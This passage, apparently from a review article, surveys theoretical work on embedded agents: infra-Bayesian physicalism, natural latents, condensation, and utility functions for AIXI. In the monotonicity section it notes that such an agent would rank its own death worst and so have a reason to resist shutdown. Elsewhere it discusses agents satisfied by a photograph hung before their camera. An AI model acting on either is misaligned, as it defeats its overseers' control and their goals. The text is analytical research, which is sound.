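The definition does not remove the boundary completely either. The boundary disappears from the second turn on, but in the first turn someone has to know which bits of the world are the agent.

### Beliefs that are sets

An agent smaller than its world can't have a complete description of that world among its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel had already developed infra-Bayesianism for such cases. It replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, which contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

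Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A prize of 1 for heads is worth 0.3 to this agent, and the same prize for tails is worth 0.4. It bets on tails, and its expected winnings are at least 0.4 whatever the true chance of heads is.

Kosoy gave Filan an example in which averaging over the set would do worse. The even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a regular pattern, and the odd ones behave in a way the agent has no hypothesis for. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If only a third of them are 1, its errors about the odd bits can prevent it from ever learning the pattern in the even ones. A set can include every possible behaviour of the odd bits, so a hypothesis can be right about the even bits without predicting the odd ones.

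In the physicalist theory, each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, which may be arrangements of atoms in one hypothesis and of quantum fields in another. Each hypothesis has a single set-valued belief that covers both these states and the possible outputs of a list of programs. For example, someone about to multiply two large numbers on a calculator doesn't know the product or what the screen will show, but knows that the two will match.

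### When does a universe run a program?

Kosoy and Appel propose that a universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change how the universe looks. Their "bridge transform" is an operation that extracts this information from a hypothesis.

Their simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and an agent with no idea which. Suppose the physical world consists of a lamp, and the agent has these beliefs about it:

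| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overlap adds up to 0.4, which is how much of the lamp's behaviour could be the same whatever the program outputs. The remaining 0.6 has to depend on the output, with the lamp off for 0 and on for 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running, so here it must give a probability of at least 0.6 to the program running.

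The general definition works by substitution. The bridge transform attaches to each possibility a set of outputs that the physical state does not distinguish. The actual output must be in the set, and replacing it with any other member must give a combination that the agent already considered possible. (For beliefs that involve probabilities, the same test applies to whole distributions.)

Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and it is on. The set can't be {0, 1}, because replacing 1 with 0 would leave the lamp on with an output of 0, which the hypothesis excludes. The set must be {1}, so the universe runs the program. If the lamp is always off, {0, 1} passes the test and the program may not be running. But {0} and {1} also pass, since a set with one member has no other output to substitute, so the program might still be running in some part of the world that the hypothesis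 does not describe.

This does not work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2, and the lamp is always off. Replacing every 0 with 1 would give the output 1 a probability of 1, which contradicts the agent's only distribution. The program then counts as running, even though nothing depends on it.

The agent locates itself in the world by looking for its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it compares the case where its code, given a red room as input, raises the left hand with the case where the code raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the code on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room. A hypothesis can therefore represent the agent's death as the universe running the code on some inputs and on no later ones.

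The agent therefore doesn't need to learn a separate bridge hypothesis of the kind Bensinger described. Kosoy and Appel think this also removes a bias. A Cartesian agent can easily form the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when all its camera's pixels go black, because that event is simple to describe in terms of its percepts. A physicalist agent should find the hypothesis extremely unlikely, because the physical event that blacks out the pixels, such as a towel covering that particular camera, is very complicated to describe.

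Putnam's rock is no longer a problem, because being able to decode a program from the rock's states doesn't mean the rock runs it. The rock would also have to be different if the program's output were different. But this test doesn't cover how the output is produced. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) notes that arranging 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid would count as running the multiplication 7 × 9. The definition lacks Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a system match the parts of the computation.

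Whether a program counts as running also depends on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis includes some fact about a program's output, the physical world automatically counts as revealing that fact. As a rough illustration, Kosoy says that the universe is always running 2 + 2. She and Appel suggest that this may be less subjective than it looks, because an agent that has learned the fact is a physical thing that depends on the fact. They have not proved that two agents will agree about which programs are running.

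### Goals about computations

The agent's loss, the quantity it tries to minimize, depends on which computations run and what they output. Kosoy and Appel considered defining it on physical states, but these differ from one hypothesis to the next. The agent would need a rule for translating each set of states into the terms of its goal, which they regard as another bridge. The list of programs is the same under every hypothesis, so the agent can switch from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields and its loss function still applies.

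To make a diamond maximizer, programmers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond. The agent would then want the universe to run that theory's computations for histories that contain a lot of diamond. It would value a simulated diamond as much as a real one. Kosoy told Filan that one can find this objectionable or liberating. It would be objectionable to someone who needed physical diamonds, for example to make drill bits.

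Real diamonds may not count, either. If the programmers used classical physics and the world is quantum, the world may not run the computations they chose. Kosoy and Appel allow for this possibility and leave open how to handle theories of physics that involve chance. Their solution to ontological crises resembles AIXI's in that both agents have an ontology that never changes. Unlike AIXI's, though, their agent's ontology covers things the agent never observes.

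### How much of Soares's list does this fill?

The theory supplies a class of environments, namely all finite sets of physical states with a belief that links them to programs. The bridge transform says what it means for one of these worlds to embed the agent. For scoring, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's physicalist intelligence as

g = −log Pr[a policy drawn at random from a baseline does at least as well]

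where doing well means having a low expected loss. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match scores 10. No agent has an infinite score, so there is no obvious physicalist AIXI, though they expect that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist.

Kosoy and Appel want a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but they still lack one. Kosoy told Filan that adapting Solomonoff's construction should not be hard, but the 2021 work lists finding a natural candidate among its open problems.

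Soares had also hoped to learn how a reasoner's existence should affect its beliefs. A physicalist agent can more or less ignore hypotheses under which its code never runs, because its choice makes no difference there. The number of copies of the agent does not matter, and Kosoy argues that nobody can count them anyway. Two servers running the same program look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

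*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* had earlier argued that even a naturalized inductor could be misled if alien civilizations ran many inductors on the same data and then fed them manipulative continuations. Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks are possible, but they think the deceptive hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely, because the prior would not penalize the true hypothesis for a complicated bridge.

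When the agent compares policies, it takes responsibility only for what its code does after a history that the universe has really run from the beginning. Without this restriction, it could never rule out being a copy with false memories, and it could not learn. The restriction also requires that any computer the agent consults has been working correctly. A theorem supports the construction by showing that the physicalist calculation gives a selfish agent the same loss as the usual one if a hypothesis describes an ordinary Cartesian environment and nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't occur.

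### The monotonicity condition

In the lamp example, the agent could be sure that the program was running but never sure that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this asymmetry, because a more detailed description of the world may always reveal further computations. But it makes a preference against a program running useless to an agent that prepares for the worst, since the worst case is always that the program runs anyway.

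Kosoy illustrates the condition with an agent that can have only two experiences, of a red room and of a green room. Suppose its designers want it to like the red room and to suffer in the green one, and choose the losses in the middle column:

| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Red only | −1 | 4 |
| Green only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

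The right-hand column gives each case the highest loss found in that case or any case with more experiences. The agent now ranks never existing as equal to a life of suffering in the green room. If it already experiences the red room, adding the green one doesn't increase its loss.

The loss can never rise when more computations run. For any agent of this type, the destruction of everything is therefore the worst possibility, and creating another, disconnected world can never do harm, though most people can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. A selfish agent of this type must rank its own death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

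Kosoy and Appel discuss several responses: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, or an agent may always give some probability to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the consequences. They argue that an AI with such a loss function would usually do close to what its user wanted, because it would go wrong mainly when the only alternative to destruction was something worse. But they give a troubling exception, in which an AI looking for a compromise between several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities by Bob's values.

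*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the deeper problem is assuming the worst. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. Because the agent assumes the worst, it assumes that unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain vast numbers of identical tortured people. If the badness of identical suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies, one more hardly matters. Under a square-root rule, the first copy adds 1 to the total, but after a million hidden copies the next adds only about 0.0005. The agent doesn't assume any hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value and the agent accepts the trade.

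Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Her theory allows that, because it makes beliefs behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed ontology. She conjectured that learning requires this good behaviour, but she did not know.

### Attempts to extend the theory

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the condition with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. If the lamp is off whatever the program does, the agent can now conclude that the program isn't running, so it can have a preference against the green room.

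A very small example, with one physical state and one program, shows the drawback. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is definitely not running, but if it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program definitely is running. Under the original transform, learning more could only narrow down the possibilities, but here it adds one that the agent had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had described almost the same repair in 2021 as a "cheap way" out, and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

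Nobody yet knows whether dropping the boundary solves the problem, because neither version of infra-Bayesian physicalism has a theory of learning. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses. She expected that if a harmless experiment could reveal which universe the agent was in, the agent would do as well as if it had known from the start. Three years later, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in the subject.

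Others have worked on the theory, but with a lot of help from Kosoy. The writer of the non-monotonic version credits her with all the mathematics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* took its starting question and several of its core ideas from her, and calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". In the approach, which Kosoy had sketched to Filan, each measurable quantity follows the usual quantum probabilities, while the agent's set of beliefs leaves the correlations between these quantities completely open. Wyeth and Hutter exclude the whole theory from the scope of their work on embedded versions of AIXI. One reader of the 2021 paper, keen to understand naturalized induction, said that newcomers immediately ran into a "giant wall of math" for which they had no intuition.

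## What has been proved about carrying concepts and goals between ontologies?

De Blanc's method looks for the best map between any two ontologies. It always produces a translation of the old goal, but nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful. John Wentworth and David Lorell instead asked when an exact map must exist. They proved theorems about this for two models of the same data, in a setting without AIXI, actions or rewards.

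### Two models with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of their surroundings. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements at different places or times, and both give the same probability to every combination of their values. Each model also contains latent variables, which are hidden quantities the agent uses to explain its observations. Alice's latents may have nothing obvious in common with Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out the value of her latent from Bob's.

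The theorem uses two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the value of the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent explains all the dependence between them. The setting requires this of both agents' latents.
- **Redundancy.** One can work out the latent's value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, suppose that a boiler is equally likely to be hot or cold and has two crude gauges. When the boiler is cold, each gauge shows 1 or 2 at random. When it is hot, each shows 3 or 4 at random. The readings have these joint probabilities:

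| | B shows 1 | B shows 2 | B shows 3 | B shows 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shows 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A shows 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A shows 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| A shows 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Whether the boiler is hot is a natural latent here, because either gauge reveals it, and someone who knows it learns nothing about one gauge by reading the other. When an exact natural latent exists, the table always has this form, with separate blocks and independence inside each block. Most tables don't have this form, so most pairs of observables have no exact natural latent.

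Bob may explain the same table differently, using the exact reading of gauge A as his latent. This is clumsy, but the setting allows it because once he knows that reading, gauge B gives him no further information about it. Alice can still translate his latent into hers, since 1 and 2 mean cold and 3 and 4 mean hot, but Bob can't translate hers into his because "hot" doesn't determine whether gauge A shows 3 or 4.

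Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, every latent that Bob could use to explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂ determines it. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always match. But two independent quantities can only match every time if neither varies. If each answer were "hot" with probability p, they would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 only when p is 0 or 1. So Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, the same argument works in reverse, and each determines the other.

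No weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂ itself, so a latent that she can recover from anything Bob might use must be recoverable from each of them. That is the redundancy condition. (Against one particular Bob she may not need it. If he happens to use the same latent as she does, translation is trivial.)

The theorem also applies to goals. Suppose Alice wants the boiler hot and then adopts Bob's ontology. For any value of Bob's latent, she can use his model to generate a possible reading of gauge A and check whether it is above 2. The theorem guarantees that every reading she could generate from that value gives the same answer. Like de Blanc's φ, this procedure maps the new ontology to the old one, but it never has to divide a new state between two old ones.

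It may also settle de Blanc's opening case, in which an agent must maintain a temperature after adopting quantum physics. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the details of distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. If the two theories predict the same thermometer readings in two parts of the gas, and the quantum theory explains how those readings are related, the agent can keep using its old goal.

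### Allowing for errors

Real variables seldom meet either condition exactly, so the theorem has an approximate form. The mediation error is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other when Bob's latent is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, that remains on average after someone sees only one of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent leaves at most

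mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In one worked example, a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and records whether each batch has more heads or tails. Bob's latent is the bias, which makes the batches exactly independent, so the mediation error is 0. Alice's latent is the majority in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Most of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6 per cent of the possibilities and leave the majority almost completely uncertain. The theorem then bounds the uncertainty in Alice's latent, given the bias, at about 0.12 bits.

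Wentworth and Lorell had also worked with a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic. It requires only that, after one observable is seen, the other adds nothing to what one knows about the latent, even if the latent can't be recovered from them. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a room's temperature, where the observables are a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. They do know whether it is in the range that fogs mirrors, and that coarser variable meets the stricter definition.

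The 2025 post was meant to prove that such a coarser variable always exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. The theorems in *Natural Latents* use the stricter definition and don't depend on this step. A year later Lorell, working with language models, proved the result with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Commenters on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) reduced the factor to 96, extended the result to any number of observables, and showed that for two observables no factor below about 1.95 can work. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent whose errors total 0.001 bits implies a recoverable one whose errors total at most 0.096 bits.

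This result matters for goals because we lose little by considering only latents we can calculate from the observables. But a goal defined on such a latent is ultimately a goal about the observables. If the observables are an agent's own sensor readings, a convincing photograph can satisfy the goal, as it could for AIXI. To avoid this, X₁ and X₂ have to be parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas. The theorem then assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what those parts are.

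### When the two models predict different things

Ontological crises usually begin with a failed prediction, but the theorem requires both models to make the same predictions. De Blanc's corridor violates this requirement. After three steps from the left end, each model assigns probability zero to the observation to which the other assigns probability one, so relaxing the requirement to allow small errors doesn't make the theorem apply.

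But Alice and Bob only have to agree about the observables they use, so we can look for an experiment that gives the same results in both corridors. Suppose the agent starts on an inner square, steps right once and then left twice, and notes what it sees after the first and third steps.

| Starting square | Seen after first step | Seen after third step |
|---|---|---|
| Old second | Neither end | Left end |
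| Old third | Right end | Neither end |
| New second | Neither end | Left end |
| New third (middle) | Neither end | Neither end |
| New fourth | Right end | Neither end |

If the agent knows that it did not start in the middle of the new corridor, the two models can give these observations the same probabilities. Which square it started on is then a natural latent, and the theorem translates the old third square as the new fourth. De Blanc's method also gave the new fourth square full value, but it gave the middle square about half. The theorem does not translate the middle square, because no starting point in the old corridor leads to that square's pair of observations. If the agent might have started there, the two models give different probabilities. The two observations then have no exact natural latent even within the five-square model, because on each occasion seeing neither end is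 compatible with two starting squares.

Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that the theorem can fail even when two agents disagree only slightly, if one measures disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as they do elsewhere. Suppose a channel carries messages a million bits long. If it works, the output equals the input, and if it's broken, the output is unrelated noise. Alice gives a probability of 2^−50 to its being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is little next to a million. Yet the whole million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, while for Bob an empty variable, which contains no bits, is natural to the same accuracy.

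A commenter doubted that this was a defect, because a short experimental report can rightly change how a scientist divides up a whole field. Wentworth and Lorell partly remedied it by choosing different latents for the channel. These still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within roughly 100 bits on what any given value of a latent implies about the messages. Wentworth and Lorell later extended this result to a general bound, which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

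Another approach is to combine the models before looking for a latent. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) proves that if a latent is natural over a weighted mixture of models, its redundancy error under each model is at most the mixture's error divided by that model's weight. The error at most doubles if two models have equal weight, but the bound is useless for a model with a weight of 2^−50. An agent that has not yet decided between two ontologies could use this theorem to look for concepts it can keep whichever one it adopts. The theorem helps much less once the evidence has nearly ruled out the ontology in which the agent's goal was written.

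In *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the tiny-mixtures problem the "main remaining loophole" and suggest that Alice and Bob could settle such differences by experiment. In the channel example, they could easily do this by comparing the first hundred bits of one message. This is a good reply if the aim is for two agents to understand each other, but in an ontological crisis the experiment causes the problem. Walking the corridor shows the agent how many squares there are, which rules out the model that contains its goal.

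### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, whereas a real ontology has many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers whole systems of latents. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a fixed list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

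Suppose the questions are what the boiler's two gauges show. Whether the boiler is hot takes one bit to record, and each gauge adds one more bit of its own. Here is how much the clerk has to carry under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Gauge A only | Gauge B only | Both gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One complete notebook per gauge | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
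| A shared hot-or-cold notebook, plus one for each gauge's own bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

No arrangement can do better than the last one, because its figures equal the information in the answers. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. Only the last column matters for ordinary data compression, so one big notebook would be enough. Separating out the shared concept is worthwhile because of the visitors with fewer questions.

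Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of questions, the notebook tagged with exactly those questions and all the more general notebooks above it form a collection. The theorem states that this collection in one condensation and the matching collection in the other determine each other. The individual notebooks need not match. For gauge A's own bit, Alice might record whether the reading is odd, while Bob might record the same thing when the boiler is cold and its opposite when the boiler is hot. Neither bit alone determines the other, but anyone who also has the hot-or-cold notebook can convert between them.

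*A summary of condensation* (2026), by Gillen and Daniel Chiang, derives the corresponding result about natural latents as a special case by putting the natural latent in the shared notebook and each observable in its own notebook. The post also applies the theory to 36 points in a plane that form four clusters in two groups. The best arrangement has latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the clusters' common shape. It is not quite perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers such cases, though recovering a concept in one system may then require a somewhat larger collection of notebooks from the other.

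Demski sees condensation and natural latents as attempts at the same thing. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026) he describes both as assuming that agents agree on a few given variables and then showing that they will also share concepts that are more abstract. Condensation also includes information that concerns only one of the given variables, which natural latents leave out. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants one in which agents can share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

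He also lists weaknesses. Some sets of variables do not have a perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. The theory measures how much information must be fetched but ignores how much computation is needed to use it. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial to him, and the results depend on it.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions that more kinds of data would meet. He considers a random walk, in which a position changes by one random step at a time. One can summarise the walk by recording the position at some moment near the middle, then at a moment within each half, and so on. Two people who choose different moments get variables that don't match, but a few of one person's variables nearly determine any one of the other's. Eisenstat leaves open whether one can improve on this looser correspondence.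 His main worked example of the stricter kind uses observations that are sums of dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. Like Wentworth and Lorell, he compares two models of the same probability distribution, so his theorem doesn't cover the corridor either.

### From gases to windows

Soares had hoped for a theory of this kind before he examined Wentworth's earlier work. He started from the energy of a gas. Someone who can't track every particle, however intelligent, can't make better long-run predictions than those based on the energy, so even a superintelligence would need that concept or an equivalent one. Soares hoped that concepts such as trees and windows are a little like energy in this respect.

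Soares was disappointed by the mathematics. Wentworth's main theorem at the time was about an infinite collection of variables, and Soares found that its conclusion was not the limit of what happens in larger and larger finite collections. He objected that there are only finitely many windows. He also suspected that it was circular to say a concept such as "window" consists of whatever one could infer about a window from all the others, since one has to know which other things are windows.

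This criticism predates the 2025 paper, whose theorems need only two observables and come with explicit error bounds, so the objection about infinity no longer applies. The objection about the gap between gases and objects like windows still does. Besides the gas, the paper's examples of natural latents are the bias of a die and the slowly changing part of a random process, and it supports these by intuition rather than calculation. Nothing comparable exists for diamond. To use the theorem to protect a diamond maximizer's goal, someone would have to find two parts of the world that each reveal the amount of diamond, are otherwise independent, and can still be identified in the agent's next theory of physics.

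### A utility function for AIXI

Other work on goals stays within AIXI's framework. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. Mennen and others had already proposed such agents, but Wyeth and Hutter found no earlier rigorous treatment of the general case.

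Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in turn t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing in turn 10 gives 0.9 and pressing in turn 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more turn, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility as closely as one likes. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its utility may still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

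They also examine how hard the resulting values are to compute. The value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is lower semicomputable and a history that breaks off gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. AIXI's usual rewards meet these conditions when they are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which adds nothing to the rewards already received. If rewards can be negative and the agent treats a break as death, the value is in general no longer lower semicomputable. These results concern the value function and don't make AIXI's choices any easier to compute than Leike and Hutter had already shown.

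A utility function on histories lets designers write the goal themselves instead of sending it through a channel. Because the history includes the agent's actions, the goal can also account for some kinds of cheating. Suppose a video shows a diamond. The designers might put the probability that the diamond is real at 0.9 if the agent has done nothing unusual, but at 0.05 if it has hung a photograph in front of the camera. A utility function on histories can use these probabilities as scores, but a function of the video alone has to score both cases equally.

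To write such a function for every possible history, the designers would need a model of the world that already identifies diamonds. If they could state how much diamond each of AIXI's candidate programs contains, the expected amount given the history would serve as the utility function, provided it was continuous. AIXI would then maximize the expected amount of diamond, even though its goal was formally about actions and percepts. So a utility function defined on histories can still give AIXI goals about the outside world. The designers would first need a way to find the diamonds in an arbitrary program, which Wyeth and Hutter don't attempt to supply.

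*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed defining an agent's utility on objects in its learned model of the environment. Designers would write specifications in advance, and the agent would look for objects in its model that match them. This requires assumptions about the environment, since a specification is useless if the model contains nothing like the intended object. Natural latents and condensation provide conditions under which a match must exist, but only between models that agree about the observables, whereas AIXI learns by giving weight to programs that disagree about them and discarding those that turn out to be wrong.

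## Have these problems given newcomers something to prove?

A complaint about AIXI has to be turned into a mathematical problem before anyone can prove something about it. One complaint is that AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. A newcomer could try to prove that some agent fails for this reason, or build an agent that predicts its own actions and show that it keeps AIXI's guarantees. They could also set AIXI aside and define what it would take for any agent to learn that its actions come from a machine inside the world. These three tasks require different knowledge, and only the first two have a clear test for when they are finished.

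### Prove the failure, repair the agent or define success

Proving a failure requires specifying an agent, an environment and a standard of failure. The rest is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and of mixtures like Solomonoff's. A beginner needs to know how semimeasures behave, what it means for one mixture to dominate another, and how to construct an environment in which a given predictor does badly. A correct proof completes the task, but the theorem may not address the original complaint. For example, the theorem about joint AIXI relies on actions that joint AIXI may never choose.

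A repair has to match guarantees that AIXI already has, so newcomers can measure their progress. Wyeth and Hutter would like joint AIXI's predictions to converge quickly on the agent's own histories in every environment in AIXI's class. Normalizing the predictor handles deterministic environments but leaves random ones and the speed of convergence open. Newcomers can also tell when a repair has failed. Wyeth could mark his theorem about self-trusting agents as broken because he had stated exactly what it was supposed to guarantee. But repairs require more background, and reflective AIXI, for example, draws on computability theory, fixed-point theorems and game theory.

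Defining success takes the least background to start on, but it is the hardest to finish because a definition can only be tested, not proved right. A definition of what it means for a world to run a program should not count rocks as running programs, should agree with the ordinary theory when an agent is separate from its world, and should lead to theorems. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does fairly well on these tests, but no proof could settle whether its monotonicity condition counts against it.

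Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, treats such work as ordinary mathematics. He recommends repeatedly writing a definition that resembles the intuitive idea, turning the informal question into a conjecture, proving or refuting it, and then improving the definition. A beginner who follows this advice always has something to prove, but may repeat these steps many times without knowing whether the definition is getting better.

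### Adapt AIXI or build a toy model?

Wyeth thinks researchers should try to prove theorems about the limits of AIXI, as complexity theorists do about the obstacles they meet. A famous example concerns whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that the answer is yes if programs can consult one oracle and no if they can consult another. This means no argument that works equally well with every oracle can settle the question, so later researchers knew which methods to avoid.

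Wyeth first presented his defence of AIXI as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of it, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough, and he expects working out the details to be useful. For example, someone might prove that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, and then find the smallest change that lets them. Designers who want to delay self-improving AI, as Wyeth does, would then know which kinds of system to avoid. He also argues that most people who work on the foundations of agency know a little about AIXI, whereas most research groups in the field invent their own mathematics, so their results do not build on one another.

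Soares had taken the opposite view in 2014, while discussing his Precommitment game. He granted that some variant of AIXItl could probably learn to win it, but he thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification when one could design a toy model for the purpose. He had in mind Botworld and work on program equilibrium, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code. Two such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate.

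In the same discussion, Soares said that he spent little time thinking about AIXI and was not trying to work out naturalized induction there. He wrote up the games because the faults of AIXI that seemed obvious to him were not obvious to everyone, and because he wanted to find common ground with researchers who study it. He meant his examples to explain a choice of research topic, which may be why he included no conjectures with them.

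A toy model suits a beginner in some ways, since anyone can run Soares's winning program and check the result. However, the program shows only that the game can be won, and someone who wants to prove more has to decide what class of games and agents the theorem should cover. AIXI comes with those classes and with existing theorems to compare against, but it takes much longer to learn.

Wyeth also doubts that there is a single best way to meet the demands on an embedded theory. He distinguishes choosing an action, choosing a policy and designing an agent. He thinks that if other parties can read an agent's code without running it, the problem becomes one of engineering, and the answer depends on details of the environment. Suppose one trader deals only with robots whose first register holds a 0, and another only with robots whose first register holds a 1. No program satisfies both, so the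 better design depends on which trader is more common.

As Russell and Subramanian would reply, the best program is still well defined once someone supplies the probabilities, but a general theory would have to explain where those probabilities come from. Solomonoff's predictor similarly depends on the choice of universal machine, but a theorem shows that changing the machine adds at most a bounded number of errors. Without a comparable theorem for agent design, a proposed ideal design may reflect little more than its author's choice of prior.

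### From a textbook problem to a theorem about AIXI

The best example of a complaint that became a theorem began as a textbook problem. In Problem 2.9 of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter asks whether Solomonoff's method can predict selected bits of a sequence, such as even bits that copy the odd ones. He thought any child would notice the copying, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would detect it.

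He offered 100 euros for an answer either way for the normalized predictor, and another 100 for a proof that it succeeds with general computable rules for selecting bits. Lattimore and colleagues answered the question in 2011 and write that it had resisted experts for six years. They were surprised that the answer depended on normalization, because as far as they knew no earlier result in the field had.

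Lattimore and colleagues used a theorem in their positive proof that they knew of through private communication. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky had proved it in 2010 but not published it. A newcomer who had the textbook but no contacts could have fully understood the problem and still lacked this theorem.

The motive was classification, and nobody involved was trying to show that AIXI fails as part of its world. Hutter included a version of joint AIXI in his 2009 list of open problems, as item 6b, but as a possible rival to AIXI. He suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables and using Solomonoff's mixture to predict them along with the percepts.

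The complaint led Wyeth to the subject, and he could find no solid formal proof of it. In their 2025 paper, he and Hutter point out that earlier writers often failed to distinguish a mixture over sequences from a mixture over environments. Once that distinction was clear, the 2011 theorem applied almost directly. Wyeth and Hutter proved in one line that joint AIXI's predictions can fail, and in one more that its predictor does not dominate AIXI's.

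The difficult mathematics was already 14 years old. Wyeth and Hutter stated the complaint precisely and recognized that an existing theorem covered it. A beginner can do this kind of work, but only after reading widely enough to recognize the theorem. According to the announcement of their paper, further advances in algorithmic information theory could strengthen the results considerably. The announcement invites strong theoretical computer scientists to help, and they do not need to know much about the foundations of agency.

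### Who proved the theorems?

The table lists some of the main results on these problems, with the year in which someone first raised the question.

| Result | Raised | Proved | Authors and their position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Solomonoff's predictor learns selected bits | 2005 | 2011 | Lattimore, doctoral student; Hutter, AIXI researcher; Gavane, VIT University in Vellore |
| A choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy | 2009, as an expectation that such choices hardly matter | 2015 | Leike, doctoral student; Hutter, AIXI researcher |
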